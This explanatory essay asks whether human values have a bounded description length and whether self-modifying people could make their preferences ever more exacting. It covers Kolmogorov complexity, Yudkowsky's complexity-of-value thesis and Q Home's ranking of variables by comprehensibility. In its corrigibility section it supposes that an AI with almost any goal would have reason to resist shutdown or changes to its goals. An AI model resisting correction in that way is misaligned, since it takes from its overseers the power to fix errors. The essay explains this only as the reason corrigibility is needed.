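# Whether the complexity of human values is bounded, and whether self-modifying humans could make their preferences ever more exacting

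## The question and the terms it needs

A person who could improve their own mind might begin to notice new differences between things and come to care about them. For example, a listener might give herself a finer sense of pitch. Recordings that used to please her would then sound slightly out of tune, so she would want better ones. Perhaps she would also want a still finer ear, which would let her hear faults in the better recordings too. If she continued, her preferences might become steadily more exacting, meaning that fewer and fewer possible outcomes would satisfy them. Or she might reach a point where she is content with her mind and her preferences.

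Roughly this question came up on LessWrong, a web forum whose members discuss reasoning and artificial intelligence. In April 2025, Q Home argued in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that the things people care about cannot behave in arbitrarily complicated ways, because people only care about what they could in principle comprehend or influence. A commenter, TristanTrim, asked whether this would still hold if people modified themselves repeatedly. Engineers can hope to build AI that respects human values if those values have a description of manageable size. The practical worry behind the exchange is that the description might keep growing as people change, in which case an AI fitted to today's concepts might serve future people badly.

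### What an AI would be aligned to

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, or at least what is good for them. *Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, describes the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". Part of the difficulty is stating what the system should aim at, and part is getting the system to aim at it.

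Much of the theory represents an agent's wants by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what its actions will bring about multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. People may not have utility functions. Someone may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences. Davidmanheim, another commenter on Q Home's post, doubted that human values are stable or coherent at all. A utility function for a person is therefore an idealisation, but a convenient one for asking how long a statement of that person's values must be.

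How much of human value an AI needs to get right depends on its job. Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) describes a task-directed AI as one that follows a series of orders from people, each limited enough in scope to be completed with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the alternative a "Sovereign", an AI that autonomously pursues long-term goals in the world. A task-directed AI asked to find a cure for cancer is finished once it has found one without killing patients or causing other serious side effects. A Sovereign has no such stopping point, and it would need something close to a complete account of what is good.

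*Task AGI* gives several reasons why task-directed AI might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, its builders can limit its power to what the task requires, and a description of one safe task is probably shorter than a description of everything that matters. The article estimates only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that the people who give the orders face temptation for as long as they hold that power. Q Home's proposal concerns only task-directed AI.

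Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, shutdown and changes to its goals. Making an AI intelligent does not by itself make it corrigible. An AI with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one, so it has a reason to resist both. Arbital connects the need for corrigibility with the complexity of value, because where one subtle error in specifying an AI's goals could be catastrophic, developers need a way to repair the error afterwards, and the AI has to let them.

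An ontology is the set of objects and properties a mind uses to describe the world. A jeweller's ontology contains diamonds, while a physicist's model of the same shop may contain only atoms, some of them in stable clouds that the jeweller would call diamonds. Q Home, who uses the diamond example, adds that a caveman could care about his spear and understand how it behaves without knowing any atomic theory. If the mind that has a preference and the mind that has to act on it describe the world differently, somebody must work out which cloud of atoms the word "diamond" refers to. A person who rebuilt their own mind could face this problem even if no AI were involved, because the old preference would refer to objects that the new mind no longer uses to describe the world.

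### Changing one's own mind

Self-modification means a deliberate change that a person makes to their own mental abilities or preferences. People already do this in mild forms when they learn languages, train their palates, meditate, or take stimulants or antidepressants. Surgeons also implant electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and sometimes alter mood. None of these methods gives a person fine control over what they will want. Drugs shift mood or attention broadly, while training takes months or years to change what someone notices and doesn't guarantee what tastes will follow.

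The most extreme form of self-modification would be editing an emulated brain, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Its owner could in principle copy it, alter one part, compare the results and keep the version they liked. The hardest version of the question, in which precise changes follow one another without end, concerns this technology. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the evidence from drugs and training applies only partly to this case.

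Such a process might stop at reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state in which a person has adjusted their judgements and principles until the two fit together and the person endorses the result. Somebody who believes that lying is always wrong, but also judges that one should lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, has not reached it. They can amend the principle or give up the judgement, and the change may unsettle other beliefs. The definition does not guarantee that the adjusting ever ends, or that two people who start with the same views will end with the same views. TristanTrim was "mildly hopeful" that self-modifying people would reach states in which they wished to remain as they were.

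### Measuring the length of a description

Asking how complex human values are requires a measure of complexity. The usual measure comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs the object. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where x is the object, U is the machine that runs the program p, and |p| is the program's length.

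A string of a million zeros and a record of a million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, are both a million bits long. The instruction "print 0 a million times" produces the zeros and takes up about two hundred bits. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the record itself produces the coin flips, because there are too few short programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows this by counting. Each program outputs at most one string, and fewer than 2<sup>n−c</sup> programs are more than c bits shorter than a string of n bits. So fewer than one in 2<sup>c</sup> strings of n bits can be shortened by more than c bits. For c = 20, that is less than one in a million.

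How random a string looks is a poor guide to the length of its shortest description. Bédard's example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π, in which every digit appears about equally often. Encoding them one by one, at four bits each, takes 40 billion bits, but a program that computes them from a formula takes only a few lines.

The measure applies to single objects. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that it doesn't require assuming a probability distribution that the object came from, as Claude Shannon's older theory of information does, so it makes sense to ask for the description length of one person's values. If a utility function represents those values, their description length is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of an outcome and returns its utility. This length depends on what else the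 program can consult. Bédard defines a conditional version, the length of the shortest program for x when the program can also use some other data y, which doesn't count toward its length. A program that can consult a human brain might be far shorter than one that can't. Arbital's claim that value is complex is about the harder case, an AI that must get things right "without further looking at humans".

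The length also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that |K<sub>A</sub>(x) − K<sub>B</sub>(x)| ≤ c for every object x. For example, putting a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of an object's shortest Python program gives a LISP program for the same object. The interpreter's length is the same for every object, so the shortest LISP program is at most that much longer than the Python one. The same argument works in the other direction.

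The constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can ruin the measurement for short ones. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, point out that it can be arbitrarily large. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any string, there is a machine on which that string has the lowest possible complexity. Conversely, *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a general-purpose machine built so that a string of zeros counts as more complex than any other string of the same length.

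Kolmogorov was not much troubled by this. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes him as supposing that the figures from reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is effectively a definite number. The choice of language can likewise be ignored if a statement of human values is as long as a novel, but if it came to a few hundred bits, the figure would mean very little because the choice of language could change it by as much.

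The choice of language also matters when two different minds are involved. Charlie Steiner objected to Q Home that a plan might be simple in an AI's internal representation and complicated in a human's. The invariance theorem allows this, since the constant for those two representations may be large. Q Home replied that there are many somewhat different scales of complexity, but that humans and AIs can share any of them. This is a claim about minds and needs an argument beyond the theorem.

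A more basic obstacle is that no program can compute description length for every object. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. If the measuring program and the search instructions took 10,000 bits, the second program would take little more than that, even with the number one million written into it. It would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the measured description length. Bédard's proof has this form.

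People can find upper limits on an object's description length, because any program that produces the object is at least as long as its shortest description. File-compression software does this routinely. No general method gives useful lower limits. Even for tiny objects the estimates are laborious. To rank strings of no more than 16 bits, Soler-Toscano and colleagues surveyed the output of more than 25 trillion very small idealised computers. In the dispute over human values, somebody who thinks the description is short could therefore settle the matter by producing it, while somebody who thinks it is long has to argue indirectly.

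Plain description length also ignores how long a program runs. Arbital considers a very small program that would pick out human value by simulating evolutionary histories until one yielded something like humanity. Such a program would be useless. For this reason, there are versions of the measure that account for running time, and Lu and Oliveira (2022) define the two main ones in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*. The first, K<sup>t</sup>, counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. The second, Leonid Levin's Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2<sup>40</sup> steps, about a trillion, scores 1,040. Levin's version is lenient, since a simulation of evolution that took 10<sup>40</sup> steps would add only 133 bits to its score for running time. Excluding such a program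 altogether takes a fixed limit.

A fixed time limit makes the measure computable in principle, because one can run every short program for the permitted time and check its output, but the search is infeasible for anything long. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) notes that time-limited figures depend on the model of computer and that no model is the right one. According to Goldberg and colleagues, some central theorems about ordinary description length also fail in general when running time is limited.

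### What "bounded" can mean

People who disagree about whether human values are bounded are often arguing about different claims. The weakest is that some finite limit exists. For people as they are now, this is close to trivial, because a human brain is physically finite. When pressed by Davidmanheim, Q Home took it as plainly true that the complexity of human cognition limits the motives it produces. But a finite limit can be astronomically large, and knowing only that a limit exists doesn't help an engineer decide what to build.

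A more interesting claim is that the limit is small enough to be useful, but whether it is depends on the use. A description that programmers write by hand has to fit in a manageable number of pages, while one that a machine learns from examples could be billions of bits long if the examples contain enough information to determine it. A task-directed AI may not need the full description. Q Home thinks a corrigible AI needs to share much less than the whole human ontology. A full statement of human values could therefore be enormous even if a safe assistant needs only a modest part of it.

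It also matters whose values the limit covers. Q Home answered TristanTrim that the principle has to hold only for current human values, not future ones, and that this should be enough to define a safe task-directed AI. That reply does not settle whether the self-modifying listener's values stay bounded. Write K<sub>n</sub> for the description length of her values after n rounds of change. Every K<sub>n</sub> may be finite while the sequence grows past any given number, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. Her values stay bounded if there is a single number B with K<sub>n</sub> ≤ B for all n. Showing that each successive brain is finite does not establish such a bound without a further premise, either that minds cannot grow without limit or that people who could go on changing themselves would at some point choose to stop.

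## The claim that human value is complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the best-known view of how complex human values already are. He holds that nobody can make a powerful AI do good by giving it a short statement of what is good. This thesis, called the complexity of value, concerns only what programmers could write into an AI, so a person can accept it while doubting that human values are complicated underneath.

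### What the thesis claims

Arbital summarises the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences", where "simple" means having a short description length. According to a reply in the article's comments, a non-meta solution writes the final goal directly into the AI, for example as an order to maximise happiness together with a rule for recognising it. A meta solution gives the AI a way to find out what people want, such as learning from labelled examples and asking people about unclear cases, or modelling the mind of the person who gives it an order. The reply also classes coherent extrapolated volition as meta. This is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The fuller statement of the thesis makes the same distinction with the term "object-level".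 An object-level preference is about the world itself, whereas a meta-level preference is about whatever people turn out to want.

The thesis therefore does not exclude a short instruction to learn values from people. "Obey the law of the country you are in" is a short instruction, although the law it refers to is very long. An instruction to find out what people value and act on it might be short in the same way. According to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule that would infer people's true values from observations of them. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky argues that the problem is solvable, though not simply, and that a wise approach would start by learning human values in detail and then refine them by reflection.

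In its fuller statement, the thesis is true if developers have no reliably knowable way, using practical and morally acceptable methods, to specify an AI's object-level preferences briefly and still get enough of the possible value (perhaps 90 per cent, or even 20). These conditions distinguish the thesis from a claim about description length alone. Suppose some 500-bit program would bring about an excellent future, but nobody could tell it apart from the vast number of other 500-bit programs that would not. A good goal would then have a description length of at most 500 bits, but the thesis would still be true. The requirement that methods be morally acceptable also helps to rule out the small program that would find human values by simulating evolution, since that program would create and discard something like a hundred billion intelligent species.

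The complexity thesis also goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, even a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone will not make an AI good. According to the complexity thesis, "good" also takes much more information to specify than "diamond". If it didn't, making an AI good might still be easy. Neither thesis implies that AI systems are naturally hostile to people.

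Arbital contrasts value with factual reasoning, which does seem to have a simple core. Ideal factual reasoning might need only two rules, to prefer simpler hypotheses and to prefer hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, and people later used those brains to work out how the planets move. An AI that learned to answer varied factual questions could be expected to generalise similarly. If value has no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a fourth. Because this prediction is about learning, it goes further than the claim about hand-written goals, and researchers could test it on AI systems trained on human writing.

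One commenter on the article doubted that the degree of complexity makes any practical difference. The commenter argued that the important question is whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to one exact statement of what they want, and that they wouldn't be ready even if everyone were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible. The reply was that the degree matters for limited tasks. If there were a simple and robust way to tell good results from catastrophic ones, people could safely give an AI modest jobs while remaining unsure about humanity's long-term future. But if it is hard even to say "paint all the cars pink" in a way that stops an AI from filling galaxies with pink cars, then a task-directed AI also needs a good deal of information about what people want. The reply seems right, though it leaves open how much information a modest job would take.

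### Many goods and many facts

Part of the case for the thesis is what Arbital calls the intrinsic complexity of value. This is the claim that the things people want an AI to achieve involve many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. The usual illustration is a list in the philosopher William Frankena's book *Ethics* (1973) of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

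One objection is that most of these are only means to a few of the others. Freedom, for instance, may matter only because free people are happier. Arbital suggests testing such claims by asking what a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would do. An agent with little power might well promote freedom, since a little more freedom often makes people a little happier. A very powerful one could instead produce an enormous number of brains and set each to maximum happiness, with no freedom involved. Anyone who thinks this outcome lacks something valuable seems to value freedom for more than the happiness it brings. But the test depends on that reaction, and a convinced hedonist may not share it.

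The length of the list is also a poor measure of complexity. Frankena's list takes up about eighty words, well under 1,000 bytes, because its readers already know what friendship and beauty are. A program could use such a short description only if it could consult a human brain. Otherwise, definitions would make up almost all of the description's length, since they would have to separate, for example, real friendship from flattery or the valuable kinds of pleasure from the rest. The entries also overlap, as pleasure and happiness do, so their number is little evidence for or against complexity.

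Value pluralists think there are several basic goods, which raises the problem of how those goods combine. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it wins on at least one dimension and loses on none. The principle settles few comparisons when there are many dimensions. Suppose there are ten, and each of two options is equally likely to come out ahead on any of them, independently of the rest. One option will then win on all ten in only one case out of 512. In every other case, the ranking depends on how much of one good is worth a given amount of another, so a full description of someone's values would have to include those exchange rates.

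Even so, pluralism does not entail that value is complex. A theory with two goods and a fixed exchange rate between them could be very short if both goods had short definitions. A theory with only one good could still be complex, because defining that good could take a lot of information.

Arbital illustrates this second possibility with a dialogue, which it admits is in some ways a very bad example, where someone asks an AI for a universe full of "worthwhile happiness". The AI first proposes filling it with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After explanations and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person living in a convincing simulation. The user objects that people's relationships ought to be real, so the AI asks what makes a relationship good, which the earlier answers did not settle.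 According to the article, coding the final definition by hand would be impossible, since it would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule that recognises pictures of cats.

The comparison with cats is apt because programmers taught machines to recognize cats by training them on examples, not by writing a rule, and the thesis allows for the same with values. But a set of examples can leave some questions unsettled. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so if the definition contained 8,000 bits of independent facts, an AI that started with no relevant knowledge would need at least 8,000 such answers. An AI that already knew a lot about people could guess many of the answers and would need far fewer. The dialogue assumes an AI that cannot guess, so it shows how much has to be specified for an AI unfamiliar with human life.

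### Whether a short principle would do

The second sub-proposition, incompressibility, holds that human values can't be reduced to one elegant principle, even one that nobody has noticed yet, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce highly valuable outcomes. Arbital mentions two failed reductions. Jeremy Bentham reduced all value to pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that human values come down to better compression of what the senses take in. A third sub-proposition, the fragility of value, concerns how much value is lost through small errors.

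The article's general reason is a counting argument that there are too few short programs to produce every long string. It says that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes could be compressed to 990 bytes. That is true, but the real fraction is far smaller. There are 2<sup>8000</sup> strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2<sup>7921</sup> programs of at most 990 bytes, so the fraction is below 2<sup>−79</sup>, or about one in 600 billion trillion. The article's figure would fit compression by ten bits, but its example is compression by ten bytes. For compression to a total of ten bytes, the fraction is below 2<sup>−7919</sup>.

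These numbers describe strings picked at random, with every string equally likely. Most strings that people deal with are more regular. Compression software routinely shrinks long English texts to less than half their size, because the same words and patterns recur in them. Human values also have regularities, because they arose through evolution, upbringing and culture. For example, love of one's children and loyalty to one's friends have causes in common, so a description of one may save space in a description of the other. How far values can be compressed depends on how much regularity of this kind they contain, and counting strings doesn't measure that.

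The thesis requires only that nobody can reduce a complete description of human values to a few lines, not that the values be strictly incompressible. Suppose the first complete description took a billion bits, and someone found enough regularities to cut it to ten million. Human values would then be highly compressible, but the description would still be much too long to write by hand.

The counting argument supports only a modest point about the burden of proof. A short principle picked without looking at human values would almost certainly fail to match them. Bentham, however, proposed his principle knowing that people pursue pleasure and avoid pain. To show that he was wrong, critics have to find cases where his principle gives the wrong answer.

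Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, look for such cases with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce across the universe, literally and for ever. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. If the principle is to minimise human suffering, the genie could painlessly kill everyone. If it is to satisfy as many human desires as possible, the genie might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, if that is easier than giving them what they want now.

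The examples are good reasons to reject these particular principles, at least for readers who recoil from the results. They cannot show that every short principle fails, and Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they have not tested every theory. There are about 2<sup>1001</sup> programs of 1,000 bits or fewer, and moral philosophers have examined only a tiny share of the goals that such programs could express, so their failure to find a good one is weak evidence that none exists. It is better evidence for the thesis as Yudkowsky states it, because someone building an AI cannot use a short program that nobody can identify.

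### Why evolution would produce many drives

Another argument starts from the origin of human motives. If a designer had built people for a single purpose, their wants might well reduce to that purpose. Natural selection does favour one thing, the spread of genes. Biologists measure an organism's success at this by its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its gene variants that it passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection for this one quantity did not produce people who want only that.

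He grants that such people are possible in principle. They wouldn't need hunger, because they could work out that someone who starves has no more children, and eat for that reason. They would give up sweets as soon as eating them began to harm their chances of reproducing, and they would have no interest in sex with contraception. They could even do without curiosity, since they could reason that investigation often brings benefits nobody can foresee.

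But they would need to understand what fitness is, and according to Yudkowsky no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. They would also need to know how to promote it. To decide how much to help a sister, for instance, they would need to know that she has a 50 per cent chance of sharing any given genetic variation with them. Someone with the goal but none of this knowledge would do very badly, and the brains of early animals could represent neither the goal nor the knowledge.

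Those animals learned from rewards. An animal that eats apples in autumn stores fat, which helps it survive the winter and mate in the spring. It can't foresee this, but if apples taste good it will look for more. Selection therefore favoured brains that found immediate things rewarding when those things had usually led to more offspring among their ancestors. Different rewards evolved for food, sex, nests, rivals and siblings.

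Much later, some of our ancestors became able to plan, and they used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Natural selection does not redesign a whole system at once, and connecting planning to the existing rewards took a much smaller change than replacing them, so the rewards stayed. A human engineer might instead have replaced them with the single goal of reproduction and recorded everything known about how to achieve it as fact. People now pursue these rewards whether or not doing so helps them reproduce, as when they have sex with contraception, eat chocolate or listen to Bach. Yudkowsky describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire".

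The argument explains well why people don't try to maximise their genetic fitness, and it makes it unsurprising that they want many different things. It doesn't show how many, since the thousand is only a figure of speech, or how much information it would take to describe them. A few dozen inborn rewards, shaped by learning and culture, might account for most human motives. Some of the complexity would then lie in what people learn, which the evolutionary argument does little to explain.

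Even if every human drive once promoted reproduction, the six-word description "whatever promoted reproduction among human ancestors" would not show that those drives are simple. A program given only this description would have to reconstruct the ancestors' bodies and surroundings in great detail before it could work out that people like music. And since natural selection works imperfectly, people's actual drives would differ from the ones that would have served their ancestors best.

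### What psychology adds

Muehlhauser and Helm look for more direct evidence in psychology and brain science as of around 2012. They report an experiment in which researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then asked each man to explain his choice while looking at the photograph he had picked, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other one instead. Few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One said he liked her smile, although the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn.

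Other studies in the survey suggest that moral judgements shift with irrelevant circumstances, such as the smell of fresh bread or whether people feel clean. The survey also cites evidence from brain science that at least two processes assign value to actions. One repeats whatever brought rewards before, while the other compares expected results with a goal. These valuations also seem to depend on a changing reference point, such as where people direct their attention or whether they think they own an object. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

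Most of this evidence bears on the last of those three adjectives. The men with the swapped photographs did not know what they wanted or why, but a want can be both hidden and simple. If the smell of bread changes someone's verdict on a crime, a program that predicts the verdict must account for the smell, but that does not mean the smell is part of what the person values about justice. Most people who learned of the influence would treat it as an error and try to correct for it.

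One of these findings could also support the opposite view. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the goal-directed process might contain something like a consistent utility function, which the habitual process hides by interfering with people's choices. If so, a person's behaviour would be more complicated than their values. How complex human values are then depends on which parts of the brain's activity count as values.

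### The values that people would keep

The most serious challenge to the evolutionary argument came from some readers of *Thou Art Godshatter*, who accepted that evolved motives are complex but denied that anything follows about a person's real values. If real values are the ones a person would endorse in reflective equilibrium, many evolved motives might be mere behaviour that the person would drop after enough thought, and the values that remained could be simple.

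Boredom is a good test case because Yudkowsky treats the wish for variety as an important part of human value. Everyone gets bored, but many people wish they were less easily bored, and they may struggle to say why the capacity for boredom is worth preserving. The challengers think anyone who wants to keep it must justify doing so, because people start with intuitions and impulses and need a reason to turn any of them into a lasting preference. The brain contains plenty of complexity that nobody would choose to keep, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome or the exact ease with which someone becomes addicted to gambling.

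Muehlhauser and Helm, who defend the complexity of present values, also concede that the values people would hold in reflective equilibrium would be less accidental than their current ones and "might be simpler and easier to specify". They suggest that someone who could choose their own preferences might no longer demand ice cream regularly.

One defence of complexity holds that simplicity is the claim that needs special evidence. Its defenders call their position an antiprediction. *Antiprediction*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, defines the word as a confident statement that sounds startling but stays close to what someone would believe in near-total ignorance. For example, if a process might take anything from nanoseconds to centuries, it sounds bold to say confidently that it will not take between one and three years. But that interval receives less than 3 per cent of the probability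 if the probability is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale from one nanosecond to one century. The defenders argue that, similarly, very few possible goals are simple, and humans are not machines that somebody has given a clean goal. On this view, expecting a simple summary of everything in a brain is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid.

The challengers asked why simplicity should count as rare, given that much of mathematics is simple. The objection is stronger than it may seem, because the result depends heavily on what the probability is spread over. Take goals whose shortest descriptions have at most 8,000 bits, and ask how likely it is that a goal needs no more than 100. If every string of 8,000 bits is equally likely to be the goal's specification, the probability is below 2<sup>−7899</sup>. If every description length from 1 to 8,000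 bits is equally likely, it is 1.25 per cent. If the probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of the length, as it was for the durations, it is about a half. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't favour complex values. Knowledge of how brains came about does favour them, but it concerns the motives people have and doesn't directly show which ones they would endorse.

The defenders also replied that the supposedly simple theories leave a lot open. Under classical utilitarianism, people should bring about as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. A programmer writing this into an AI would have to decide whether total or average happiness matters, whether two identical minds with identical experiences count twice, and how to compare infinite worlds. The programmer would also need a test for happiness. A program that stores its reward as a number does not obviously become ten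 times happier when that number becomes ten times larger, and it is unclear how much less a mind matters morally as it gradually loses memory and intelligence. Different answers lead to very different futures, and after decades of work utilitarians have no theory that settles all these questions.

The challengers answered that until recently few utilitarians had any reason to state their theory precisely enough for a machine, so the lack of progress proves little. They also argued that if even utilitarianism is complex, then perhaps all values are, which gives no reason to think that ordinary human values are more complex than those of an agent that maximises pleasure. Choosing among theories also differs from describing one. Ten choices with four options each take only 20 bits to specify, although they distinguish more than a million versions of the theory. The defenders' list of open questions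 therefore shows how easily a programmer could pick the wrong version. To show that the right version is long, they would need to show that its definitions are long, and the definition of happiness is the most likely to be.

Another reply is that some values give people a reason to keep them. Someone who wants varied experiences, or wants to protect the people they love, has a reason to avoid any line of thought that would end that desire. Such values could survive reflection as long as the person controls it. But false beliefs can also lead people to avoid thoughts that would undermine those beliefs, and people don't usually count that in a belief's favour. If values are like beliefs in this respect, good reflection might remove even the values people have reason to protect. How far they are alike in this way is a question in moral philosophy that facts about evolution and description length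 can't settle.

Reflection may also be better at ranking desires than at deleting them. Someone who would rather write a novel than read funny websites will, on reflection, put the novel first, but they may still want to enjoy the websites after a good day's work. If most reflection is like this, it won't shorten the description of a person's values much, because the description must still include every minor taste, along with a rule about when it should give way. The challengers are right that complex evolved motives don't establish that endorsed values are complex. But they have not given much reason to expect that the values people in general would endorse have a short description. A short description is most plausible for someone who already feels strongly that their values ought to be simple, since people who start with different intuitions may reach different conclusions.

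Such a person would still have to find out what the simple answer is. One defender pointed out that until they do, they can only give an AI their present uncertainty, which may take a long description even if the right answer is short. The challengers replied that whether the answer is short or long still affects what to work on now. Someone who expects a short answer has reason to spend the next few decades looking for it, hoping to write it directly into an AI, while someone who expects a long one should work on machines that learn what people value.

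## The claim that people can only care about what they can comprehend

Q Home cites Yudkowsky's account of how human drives evolved as evidence that limited brainpower shaped human values, and argues that it still limits them. On this view, the things people care about have to behave simply enough for a human mind to follow, even if the laws of physics are arbitrarily complicated. If this limit exists, it restricts one kind of complexity in human values, no matter how long a full description of them is.

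### From past limits to present values

The argument begins with the claim that people in the past could not have pursued anything too hard for them to comprehend or influence, so no such thing could have become one of their values. For example, nobody in the Stone Age wanted the electrons in a flint to be arranged in a particular way.

Q Home then claims that new values always grow out of similar, older ones. People enjoy subtle pleasures because these resemble cruder ones, and care about elaborate ideas of fairness because these resemble simpler ones. Even the wish for a real strawberry starts from the look and taste of strawberries. On this view, people today are unlikely to care about anything hard to comprehend or influence unless it is connected to something simpler. This is meant to apply even to things that people have since learned to understand or control.

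The limit concerns what people could do in principle, even if they don't know that a thing exists. In Q Home's example, cave people could easily change the number of stone knives made of quantum waves, since all stone knives are made of quantum waves. Q Home also cites history as support: prehistoric people already had friendship, love and adventure, and later advances in knowledge did not change human values very much.

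The claim about new values allows more change than it may seem to, because it limits each step but not the total change. A child who likes counting may come to like puzzles, then algebra, and eventually a branch of geometry that a few hundred people understand. Each interest resembles the one before, but the child who liked counting could not have comprehended the geometry. Q Home can reply that the geometry is connected to something simpler. But if a long enough chain of resemblances counts as a connection, the exception could cover almost anything. Present people's lifespans and brain sizes keep such chains fairly short. Q Home accordingly says that the limit holds "at least before humans start unlimited self-modification".

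### Ranking things by how easy they are to comprehend

To use the principle, an engineer would need a way to measure how comprehensible a thing is. Q Home proposes ranking variables by how easily people can comprehend and influence them. A variable is anything that can change, such as the position of a ball or the strength of someone's hunger. The easiest variables make up a class called V1, slightly harder ones make up V2, and so on. The boundaries between classes are partly arbitrary, but Q Home claims that no class is empty and that difficulty never jumps sharply from one class to the next.

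A few simple properties are supposed to determine the ranking. For example, a green ball is easier to follow if it moves continuously instead of vanishing and reappearing elsewhere, moves smoothly without sudden turns, is slow compared with other things in view, and doesn't have countless separate parts. Q Home wants to define such properties mathematically for sensory data, then check how far any other variable has them, including variables that nobody can observe directly.

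The ranking also includes actions, from the simplest to the most intricate, and a variable is easy to influence if simple actions affect it. Q Home admits this definition is incomplete. By these standards a chair is easier than a fly, which is small and fast, and also easier than the Empire State Building, which is too big to move or to see in detail. Hunger is easier than anger because simple actions switch it on and off. A train and a dog are harder to compare, since the train is faster and heavier but runs on a track and has no brain. Putting both on one scale requires deciding how much speed matters compared with predictability, and Q Home accepts that any such scale involves arbitrary choices and loses information.

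The main worked example is a diamond, which Q Home considers at five levels:

- **Images of the diamond** hold still or move smoothly, and a person can change them by turning their head.
- **The cloud of atoms that people call the diamond** behaves in much the same way. It stays where someone puts it and moves when someone pushes it.
- **The individual atoms** are much harder to deal with because they are so small. A one-carat diamond contains about 10<sup>22</sup> of them, and no ordinary movement of the hand picks one out.
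- **The individual photons bouncing off the diamond** are harder again because of their speed, although apart from that they behave quite simply.
- **Quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and other objects** come last. These are correlations that follow a logic unlike anything in everyday life, and people have no simple way to notice or control them.

The principle predicts that people are most likely to care about the images or the cloud of atoms and least likely to care about the entanglements. That seems right, though almost any theory of value would probably predict the same.

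The ranking alone doesn't explain why a buyer wants the diamond and not a picture of it, since both are near the top. Q Home proposes building a series of models of the world. The first uses only V1 variables, the second can also use V2 variables but has to predict more, and so on. A model that contains lasting physical objects can predict what someone will see on reopening a closed drawer more easily than one that contains only images. Some of those objects will behave much like the images, so an AI could identify the real diamond as the object that behaves like the diamond's image. Anything the last model leaves out counts as noise, which an AI may need to predict but nobody values for its own sake.

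### Comprehensible things with long descriptions

The ranking does not measure description length, as Q Home said when TristanTrim raised the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape defined by a very short equation. A clearer example, also from Q Home, is an imagined Super Mario game that contains a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose outputs look random. A player can easily care about Mario's position, which changes smoothly and responds to the controls, but hardly any player could care about the generator's current value, which jumps many times a second. Yet that value has a short description, consisting of the generator's code, its starting number and the number of steps it has run.

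The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If someone wants their favourite beach left exactly as it is, their wish is easy to comprehend, but an AI that could not look at the beach would need an enormously long description covering every pebble.

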